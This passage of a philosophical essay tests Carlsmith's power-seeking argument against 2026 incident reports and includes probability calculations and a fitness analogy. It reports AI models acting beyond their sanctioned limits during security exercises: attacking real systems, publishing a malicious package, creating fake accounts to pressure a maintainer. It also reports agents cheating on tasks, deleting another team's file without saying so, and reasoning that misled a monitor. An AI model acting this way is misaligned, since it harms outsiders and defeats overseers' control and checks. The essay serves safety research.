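The investigators also edited the record of the incident to include stronger signs that the internet was real, then restarted the model from the edited version. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, the edits raised the share of replays in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the edits. If a false belief had been the only cause, correcting it should have made the model act outside the exercise much less often.

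Another set of replays is evidence that the model's beliefs did affect its actions, but only when it was certain rather than doubtful. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

A simple calculation shows why this can still be a problem with objectives. Let p be the probability that the target is real, G the value an agent places on finishing the exercise if everything is simulated, and L how bad it considers an attack on a real organisation. The agent will continue if

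(1 − p)G > pL, which means that L < G(1 − p)/p.

In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. An agent that continues at 5% must consider a real attack less than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, or less than 99 times as bad if it continues at 1%. Most people would consider breaking into a stranger's systems far more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise. If the model weighed the two outcomes at all, it gave too little weight to harming outsiders, which is a fault in its objectives.

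Biased reasoning is harder to classify. Carlsmith contrasts flawed objectives with false beliefs, but a flawed objective can cause a false belief. Suppose training had rewarded the share-buying system for making trades, and it therefore ignored signs that the price would fall. It would lose money because of a false belief, but it would have that belief because of the objective it learned in training. Carlsmith's definition does not specify whether to classify the failure by the belief or by the objective that caused it.

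Some of Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5's beliefs were of this kind. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. Later in the same run, when it had more evidence, it usually did so in less than a quarter of them. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when investigators described their question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% when they did not. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

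The case for misalignment is weaker for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. Its behaviour is closer to an honest mistake, although it almost never checked its assumption. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

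### What happened when testers corrected the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did then, and had switched off some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reported no real-world harm.

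AISI's first technical report, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, left it uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to supply the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

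After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

The model's answers improved but its behaviour did not, so a false belief about the maintainer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An explicit prohibition reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%, although with 25 replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to an order than to information about who would be hurt. We would expect this if training had taught it to obey explicit limits but had given it little concern for people the limits did not mention, which would be a problem with its objectives.

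The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The incidents were different, but the position of the information may also matter. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent result the model had received, while AISI's additions were in a summary of past work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder about the scope of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. Such a tendency is not obviously an objective, a false belief or a lack of skill, so Carlsmith's second question has no clear answer for that part of the behaviour.

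What a model says when questioned can also differ from whatever guides it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have affected Mythos 5's answers to direct questions more than its conduct in difficult tasks. If so, the answers are poor evidence of what the model "believed" while attacking. This difference is not limited to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

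AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. The incident was an alignment failure by that definition before anyone ran a replay, because the definition applies whether the cause was an objective or a belief. Carlsmith's definition depends on which it was, so a reader who takes the word "misaligned" from reports like AISI's and inserts it in his premises has skipped the question of cause.

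Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that AISI had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it thought this was unnecessary for models with alignment training. The behaviour was still unintended, since designers can fail to forbid something without wanting it to happen. But the incident does not show what the model would have done with a solvable task and clear limits.

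### Is breaking in to finish a task power-seeking?

The third question has a broad reading and a narrow one. On the broad reading, a system seeks power if it tries to gain things useful for many purposes, such as money, credentials or influence over people, even if only to complete its assigned task. Mythos 5 did this in both incidents. While trying to publish its package, it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. In AISI's test, it tried to influence the maintainer with fake accounts.

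On the narrow reading, a system seeks power only if it tries to gain power that will outlast the task or to stop people from controlling it. Nothing in Anthropic's assessment meets this standard. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 deceived people in AISI's test, but apparently only to solve the exercise.

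| Case | Unintended? | Due to objectives? | Power-seeking, broad reading? | Power-seeking, narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| The internal research model attacks outside systems | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | Yes | Not yet clear | Yes | No evidence |
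| Mythos 5 attacks a software project in AISI's test | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

Carlsmith's example of a grid controller supports the broad reading, since he would count it as misaligned power-seeking if the controller broke into other computers, even if it only wanted to serve its town better. By this standard, there are now public examples of misaligned power-seeking, which Hadshar could not find in 2023. Someone who prefers the narrow reading can accept all the facts about these incidents and still say that none of them is an example of misaligned power-seeking.

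The broad reading makes the third premise easier to support and the fifth harder. If entering one database for an afternoon counts as seeking power, systems that never seek power are harder to build. But a typical case of power-seeking is then small and temporary, so it is less likely to grow until humanity loses control. A reader equivocates by counting the incidents as power-seeking on the broad reading and then imagining systems that hold on to power when judging the fifth premise.

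The incidents provide some evidence for instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money without being told to, because money would help with the task, as the thesis predicts. This supports Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will pursue power, but not his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because nothing in the incidents suggests that the model would have disempowered anyone.

Another set of Anthropic's replays shows how much an agent's pursuit of power can depend on its alternatives. Investigators told the internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if it had a valid reason to think a fault had made the exercise impossible. In replays from the point where its original target went offline, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, after it had started to wonder whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns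 in 40% of cases. The offer raised A, the value of the best alternative in the earlier inequality for when an agent will seek power. The model's pursuit of access was therefore easy to discourage, at least early on.

Even on the broad reading, the incidents do not fully establish the third premise, which concerns the inputs that systems would receive if deployed. The models in these incidents were taking security tests without their usual safeguards and had been told to break into things. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A model could have behaved this way in the tests and still be practically PS-aligned in a job that never involves hacking, just as the grid controller could be safe in a calm region.

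### Damage and the response to warnings

The answer to the fourth question is no in every case. The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all fifteen machines that installed it belonged to security companies scanning new software for threats. The break-ins may have been serious for the organisations affected, but they add almost nothing towards a total of $1 trillion.

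Incidents are more useful as evidence about how people respond to warning shots, which is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting the fourth premise. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. This is a clear improvement, but 30% is still high for behaviour the company was trying to prevent.

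Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the original behaviour. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. But a newer monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Biased reasoning could therefore make warnings rarer, as Carlsmith feared, even without any plan to deceive, because a false conclusion in a model's reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it.

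### Misbehaviour that has nothing to do with power

Many tests of AI agents answer the first question, and perhaps the second, but not the third. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

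This cheating rate does not show how often agents seek power, although Gray Swan lists it under "loss of control", one of its categories of catastrophic risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Nobody intended this, and it may have come from flawed objectives, but deleting the file gave the agent no power that it could use for anything else. Crossing a boundary could involve gaining power, for example if the boundary protects someone's account, but the rate does not count such cases separately.

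The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same model. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but the model never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's larger set of simulated security exercises. Cheating could still be an early sign of something worse. InternetUA also mentions a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour. To use a cheating rate as evidence for the third premise, one would need to know how often cheating develops into power-seeking.

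### Safe because aligned, or because limited?

Most tests find that most models rarely do anything dangerous, and it is tempting to count this against the third premise. But a system may be harmless because it does not seek power or because it is bad at it. Suppose that the risk from a system is the probability that it attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Two systems could then have the same risk for different reasons:

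20% × 0.5% = 0.1% and 0.2% × 50% = 0.1%.

If the first system becomes as capable as the second, half of its attempts succeed and its risk rises to 10%, even though its objectives have not changed.

AISI's larger set of exercises shows this difference in real models. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios to test how often models would try to deliver malicious code to outsiders, and classified the models' stated reasons for not doing so.

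| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

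GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles. Its score is therefore weaker evidence that it was practically PS-aligned, since it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its output described the results it was receiving as fabricated.

The same question arises about the overall risk from today's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a claim about their abilities rather than their goals. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,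 Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report.

On this view, the low risk in 2026 is mostly evidence about the first premise, which concerns what AI systems can do. It is little evidence about how hard it is to build capable systems that do not seek power. The risk may also not stay low, since capabilities are improving. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold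 for AI systems that automate research.

Experiments that look for harmful intentions more directly have had mixed results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This counts somewhat in the models' favour, because secretly weakening research that might later restrict AI systems would be closer to power-seeking on the narrow reading than anything Mythos 5 did.

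A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Across AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models were better aligned or only better at recognising the situation. This matters for the third premise because a system that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test and still be practically PS-misaligned once deployed.

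## Is a premise that is true by definition a fault, and how should the evidence it needs be recorded?

A premise that is true by definition is a fault only if people rely on it for information about the world. Every argument needs steps that connect its other premises, and the claim that deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems seek power is one of these. It states what would follow if such systems were deployed, and we then need evidence that they will be. Biologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about "the survival of the fittest", and one of their solutions suggests how to repair the definition of practical PS-alignment and what drawbacks the repair would have.

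### The survival of the fittest

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" to sum up Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection. Critics objected that it is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" only means that the organisms that leave the most offspring do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists have often encouraged this objection by defining fitness this way.

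The objection matters because biologists use fitness to explain things. Suppose dark moths leave more offspring than pale moths on sooty trees. If "fitter" only means "left more offspring", a biologist who says the dark moths did better because they were fitter has merely repeated the observation.

In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a disposition. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and an organism can be disposed to leave many offspring but leave none. In a simple version of this definition, x is fitter than y in an environment if x has more than a 50% chance of leaving more offspring there than y. If lightning kills the better camouflaged of two moths before it breeds, that moth was still the fitter one. On this definition, "The fitter moth left more offspring" can be false. Fitness can also help explain why it is usually true,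 because the disposition depends on features such as colour that biologists can examine separately.

The new definition had its own problem, because a definition of fitness has to account for variation in the number of offspring as well as the average. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, another alternates between one and three, and their descendants do the same. Both average two, but after ten generations the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants in the latest generation and the second has 3⁵ = 243. Other cases require further corrections. The philosopher Robert Brandon left part of his formula blank, to be filled in for each environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the list of corrections may be endless, because every strategy for reproducing leads competitors to develop a counter-strategy. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey have since proposed a complete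 formula, based on how an organism's possible lines of descent would grow over an unlimited number of generations.

Fitness is also hard to measure. Suppose biologists estimate that two populations will leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation is split equally. Either the estimate was wrong or the split was due to chance. Counting the offspring of earlier generations doesn't show which, because chance may have affected those numbers too. The biologists need separate evidence about how well each population copes with its environment.

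*Fitness as a function*, a 1986 philosophy paper, objects that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving" and at best points to an explanation. When someone says that sugar dissolves because it is soluble, we learn that something about sugar makes it dissolve, but we have to study its molecules to find out what.

### Could PS-alignment be a disposition?

Practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system will receive, so it resembles fitness defined by actual survival. Full PS-alignment is a disposition, but a very demanding one, because misaligned power-seeking on a single physically possible input rules it out. A definition like Mills and Beatty's would fall between them. For example, we could call a system "PS-prone" in an environment if it has more than a 1% chance per year of making a misaligned attempt to gain power there.

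If a certain kind of storm would trigger a grid controller's power-seeking, and the controller had a 2% chance each year of facing one, it would be PS-prone even if the storm never came. The claim "Deployed PS-prone systems seek power" could therefore be false. Testers could also apply the label to a controller before deployment, by simulating the weather where it would operate.

However, even after the repair, the step from the label to the behaviour would remain nearly certain for systems in wide use, but because of arithmetic rather than a definition. If 100 controllers each have an independent 2% chance of an attempt within a year, the probability of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 1,000 controllers, it is almost 100%.

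The drawbacks are similar to those in biology. Two controllers might each have a 2% chance of seeking power, but one would try to take over a neighbouring office's computers and the other a whole country's grid. A definition based only on probability would miss the most important difference between them. The environment would also be hard to specify, because people would change their precautions after an incident and a capable system might change its methods in response. Tests can easily miss a low rate of power-seeking, so testers would learn more from separate evidence about the system's objectives, much as biologists learn more by studying the moths' colour.

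Darwin's defenders had to revise the definition of fitness because fitness was supposed to explain survival. Carlsmith says a system seeks power because its objectives are flawed and power would help it achieve them, and he uses the label "practically PS-misaligned" only to sort systems by what they will do. His definition is therefore adequate for stating the argument, but a developer who wants to predict how a system will behave in a new setting would do better to estimate its disposition to seek power.

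### Carnap's way of dividing a theory

Rudolf Carnap found a general way to separate what a theory says about the world from what it says about its own terms, building on work by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Let t be a new term, and let T(t) be everything the theory says using it. Carnap divided the theory into two parts:

- the empirical part, ∃x T(x), which says that something plays the role the theory describes;
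- the definitional part, ∃x T(x) → T(t), which says that if anything plays this role, t does.

For example, an early theory of heredity might have been that genes pass from parent to offspring and affect the colour of peas. This is equivalent to an empirical claim that something does this, combined with a definitional claim that if something does, genes do. If nothing passed from parent to offspring and affected the colour of peas, the empirical claim would be false, but the definitional claim would still be true because it is conditional on something doing so.

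To apply this to practical PS-misalignment, let P(s) mean, as before, that system s is practically PS-misaligned in deployment, and D(s) that someone deploys it. Let S(s) mean that s engages in misaligned power-seeking after deployment. The disputed step is then

for every s, if P(s) and D(s), then S(s).

For the empirical part, we replace P with "some property F":

there is a property F such that, for every s, if F(s) and D(s), then S(s).

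This is true whatever AI systems are like, because F could be a property that nothing has, such as being both switched on and switched off. The disputed step therefore has no empirical content. The result changes if we add that somebody deploys a system with the property:

there is a property F such that every deployed system with F seeks power, and at least one deployed system has F.

Suppose the premise is that, for some property F, at least one deployed system has F and all deployed systems with F engage in misaligned power-seeking. This is true if and only if at least one deployed system engages in misaligned power-seeking. If the premise is true, any deployed system with F seeks power in this way. Conversely, if any deployed system seeks power in this way, F can be the property of doing so. The premise's only empirical content is therefore that such a system exists.

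A more ambitious theory could require F to be a feature of a system's objectives that causes the power-seeking and that testers can identify before deployment. Such a feature may not exist, since power-seeking could have many unrelated causes or depend mainly on circumstances. Finding one would be a real discovery, like learning which property of sugar molecules makes sugar dissolve.

Carnap's method assumes that we already understand all the other words in the theory. These include "objectives" and "power", whose boundaries are unclear. The method can therefore remove one label from the argument, but it can't settle what counts as an objective.

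### When a definitional step misleads

A definitional step is harmless if its author labels it as one, uses the defined term in a single sense, and argues separately that something fits the definition. Carlsmith largely does this with practical PS-misalignment, since he argues separately that people may build and deploy such systems.

The same step misleads if someone counts it as evidence. Suppose a survey found that every AI researcher agreed that deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems would seek power. Their agreement would show that they understood the definition, but it should not make anyone more worried about AI.

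Treating the definitional step as a finding and giving it a credence is also misleading. If a reader adds it to Carlsmith's argument as a seventh premise and cautiously gives it 90%, the total falls from 5.1% to 4.6% for no reason.

A subtler mistake is to believe a claim because of a word's ordinary associations. "Power-seeking" suggests ambition and greed, but a system that makes a backup copy of itself might meet the definition. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. Readers can check for this mistake by replacing "practically PS-misaligned" with an invented label such as "type Q". If the claim that type Q systems are hard to avoid then seems less likely, some of their confidence came from the original wording.

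### A procedure for recording the evidence

The following procedure separates the part of a premise that is true by definition from the part that needs evidence. The example is Carlsmith's fifth premise, that some of the misaligned power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

1. **Substitute the full definitions.** The premise becomes: some active efforts by AI systems to gain or keep power, which their designers did not intend and which come from problems with the systems' objectives, will grow in total until nearly all humans have permanently lost power over their future.
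2. **Strike out whatever follows by logic from the definitions and earlier premises.** The fourth premise already says that there are such efforts and that they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. What remains is that they will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
3. **State what must exist for the rest to matter.** There must be high-impact misaligned power-seeking. If there is none, the fifth premise has no subject.
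4. **Keep one sense of each term throughout.** A reader who decides that people living comfortably on Earth under AI rule have lost power must also count them as disempowered in the sixth premise.
5. **Give each remaining claim its own credence.** A reader might think it 50% likely that humans will lose power, and 80% likely that the loss would be permanent if it happened. The fifth premise then has a probability of 40%.
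6. **Change a definition and check that the overall probability stays the same.** Suppose "disempowerment" no longer has to be permanent, and only permanent disempowerment can be an existential catastrophe. The fifth premise rises to 50%, and the sixth should fall from 95% to 80% × 95% = 76%. Their product is 38% either way.
7. **Name observations that would count for and against each claim.** If AI systems kept control of important infrastructure despite repeated efforts to remove them, that would support the premise. If people regained control quickly after each serious incident, and later incidents did less damage, that would count against it.

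The credences in the fifth step must be conditional on the earlier premises. Thorstad restates the six premises without these conditions, which doesn't matter for his purposes because he does not multiply them. A reader who did would be multiplying unconditional probabilities, which with Carlsmith's figures are 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The result would be about 0.003% instead of 5%, because the doubt about each early premise would be counted again in every later one.

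The table applies the procedure to all six premises. The remaining questions are empirical for the first five, but the sixth also includes a question of value, which observation alone can't answer.

| Premise | What the definitions settle | What remains | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | Any APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do | Whether anyone can build one at a reasonable cost by 2070 | Tests of research, hacking and persuasion; tests of whether planning drives a system's behaviour; trends in cost |
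| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | If APS systems are the cheapest way to make something people will pay for, that counts as an incentive | Whether they are the cheapest or best way to do valuable work | Cost and performance of planning systems compared with specialised tools |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | A practically PS-misaligned system would seek power if deployed | Whether flawed objectives are hard to avoid, whether they lead to power-seeking, and whether the resulting systems look attractive | Training experiments; replays of incidents; how often testing catches dangerous systems |
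| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with high impact | Deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems seek power | Whether people deploy them, and whether the damage exceeds $1 trillion | Decisions by companies and governments after warnings; the damage from incidents; the history of other dangerous technologies |
| 5. This disempowers nearly all of humanity | The power-seeking is unintended and comes from flawed objectives | Whether it grows that far, and whether the loss is permanent | How well people regain control after incidents; whether new technology favours attackers or defenders |
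| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Designers did not intend it; on Ord's definition, nothing about how good the future would be | What the AI systems would do with their power, and how much that future would be worth | Evidence about the systems' objectives and whether they are conscious; moral argument |

The row for the third premise is the most crowded. To find how much of the premise's 40% depends on instrumental convergence, a reader has to divide the premise further, and Carlsmith's later work offers a way to do this.

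### Carlsmith's 2024 framework

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists seven conditions that would have to be true for an AI system to rationally try to take over the world. He focuses on takeover for simplicity, but says the same conditions apply to milder behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Four conditions concern the system's ability to act as an agent, two its goals, and one its incentives.

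| Condition | An example in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The system can make plans and carry them out. | A thermostat reacts to the temperature without planning. |
| Planning drives its behaviour in this case. | A language model could write a good plan, but does not choose its words by predicting their effects. |
| It follows its plans through. | Someone resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. |
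| It considers plans for taking over. | A sociopath without guilt never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, though it would pay. |
| It cares about causing some outcome in the world. | A system cares only about following certain rules. |
| It cares about a long enough period. | A system has five minutes to fetch coffee, which is too short for a takeover to help. |
| It prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative. | Someone would rather spend the week with family than leave to gain power. |

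The framework is more careful than the 2021 report about the grid controller that never considers seeking power. A system might overlook a plan that it would have rejected anyway, just as most people who are asked to get a friend coffee don't consider conquering the world to make sure they get it. Or it might overlook a plan that it would have chosen, like the sociopath. In the first case, the system is safe because its motivations would lead it to reject the plan, but in the second it is safe only until it thinks of the plan, so developers would need evidence that it will keep overlooking it.

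The last condition depends on five factors. Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of success, B how much it values the result of a successful takeover, H how much it minds what it would have to do to succeed, C how bad it considers a failed attempt, and A the value it places on the best alternative. As a simple formula, the system prefers to attempt a takeover if

p(B − H) − (1 − p)C > A.

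This is nearly the same as the earlier inequality for when an agent will seek power, except that Carlsmith's H covers only what the system would do in the cases where it succeeds.

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates these factors with an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, and spend the rest of her life on the run. Suppose she values the money at 40 under those conditions, counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 10 and failure as a loss of 30, and values her present life at 10.

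| Her situation | p(B − H) − (1 − p)C | Her present life | Does she attempt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 0 | 10 | No |
| Her chance of success rises to 90% | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24 | 10 | Yes |
| The same, but she minds the dishonesty at 30 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | 10 | No |

Her company can influence several of these numbers, for instance by improving its security or treating her better. Developers can try to shape an AI system's goals and the options it has. Carlsmith compares this to how societies reduce crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

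The framework also contains a step that is true almost entirely by definition. If a system considers taking over, prefers this to every alternative, chooses rationally and follows its plans through, then it attempts a takeover. But the conditions are now listed separately, so a reader who doubts instrumental convergence can say whether the doubt is about the system's time horizon, its scruples or its chance of success.

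### What would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit?

Thorstad says Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity, needs "a correspondingly strong argument". Carlsmith's framework helps show what that argument would have to cover. The usefulness of power bears mainly on B, and the other four factors need their own evidence.

Carlsmith expects the conditions about agency and goals to hold by default, because companies are trying to build assistants that can plan and carry out long tasks. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions. He is less sure about the time-horizon condition, since many useful tasks are short. He finds the case for the incentive condition "much less clear", even for superintelligent systems.

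He also explains why earlier writers could pay little attention to incentives. They tended to imagine a system that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For such a system p is close to 1, so it has little reason to worry about failure. With so many methods available, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its scruples, so H is close to zero. The inequality is then roughly

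B > A,

and even a slight advantage from ruling the world is enough. In an example of Bostrom's, a system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little effort or risk Bostrom imagined a takeover would involve.

Even then, B might not be greater than A. Someone might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but see no point in conquering one by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Having many methods also helps only a system that objects to particular methods. If a system objects to the disempowerment of humanity itself, that objection lowers B whichever method it chooses, because every successful takeover disempowers humanity.

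Defenders can therefore meet Thorstad's demand in two ways. They can give evidence that some systems will be able to take over very easily and that training will not make them object to the result. Or they can accept that a takeover would be difficult and give evidence about all five factors. The first option requires stronger claims about what AI systems will be able to do, while the second requires much more knowledge of what they will want. The incidents with real systems provide some evidence about scruples and alternatives in particular tasks, but little about what a system would do with an easy chance to take over.

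### How more detail can make an estimate worse

A longer list of conditions tends to lower the overall probability, as Soares warned about the six premises. The 2024 framework has seven conditions, and a reader who gives each of them 80% and multiplies gets about 21%. But the first six may well have a common cause, since companies want assistants that plan, follow through and care about results. If there is an 80% chance that all six hold, and an 80% chance that the seventh holds if they do, the overall probability is 64%. Under the procedure's fifth step, claims that are likely to be true or false together should therefore share one credence.

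Carlsmith adds that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too low a probability. As one check, he rewrites the argument in positive terms, asking at each step how likely things are to go well. Suppose a reader thinks each of the six premises is 95% likely but is reluctant to give a figure above 80%. The negative version yields 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In the positive version, the reader can say that each step has a 5% chance of going well, which implies a risk of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The gap between the two answers reveals the bias. The check fails for someone who avoids all extreme figures and says 20% instead of 5%, because both versions then give 26%.

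Using fewer premises does not solve the problem, because it can be hard to see in a short argument that several things have to happen. An estimate can then be too high without any explicit step where a reader might notice the error.

Precision can also exclude real dangers. Carlsmith encourages others to make his premises more exact, but warns that "overly-precise versions can also artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". His own premises already leave some out. For example, somebody might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. The 2024 framework covers only systems that rationally choose takeover as a means to something else, so it leaves out a system that values power for its own sake. It also barely covers cases where many systems each gain a bit more freedom or money until humans have lost control, without any system having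 planned it.

The remedy is to record what the premises leave out as a separate item:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, all premises true) + P(catastrophe, at least one premise false).

Carlsmith said in 2021 that he would probably add a percentage point or two to his 5% for power-seeking scenarios that did not strictly fit his premises, for a total of about 6% or 7%. Recording this addition as a separate item also makes the procedure's sixth step more reliable. If a stricter definition of planning excludes systems that account for half a percentage point of the 5%, the product of the six premises falls to about 4.5%, the separate item rises by half a point, and the total is unchanged. Without a record of the excluded cases, a reader would think that the risk had fallen. If most of the total ended up in the separate item, the definitions would have become too narrow to describe the catastrophe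 that people are worried about.
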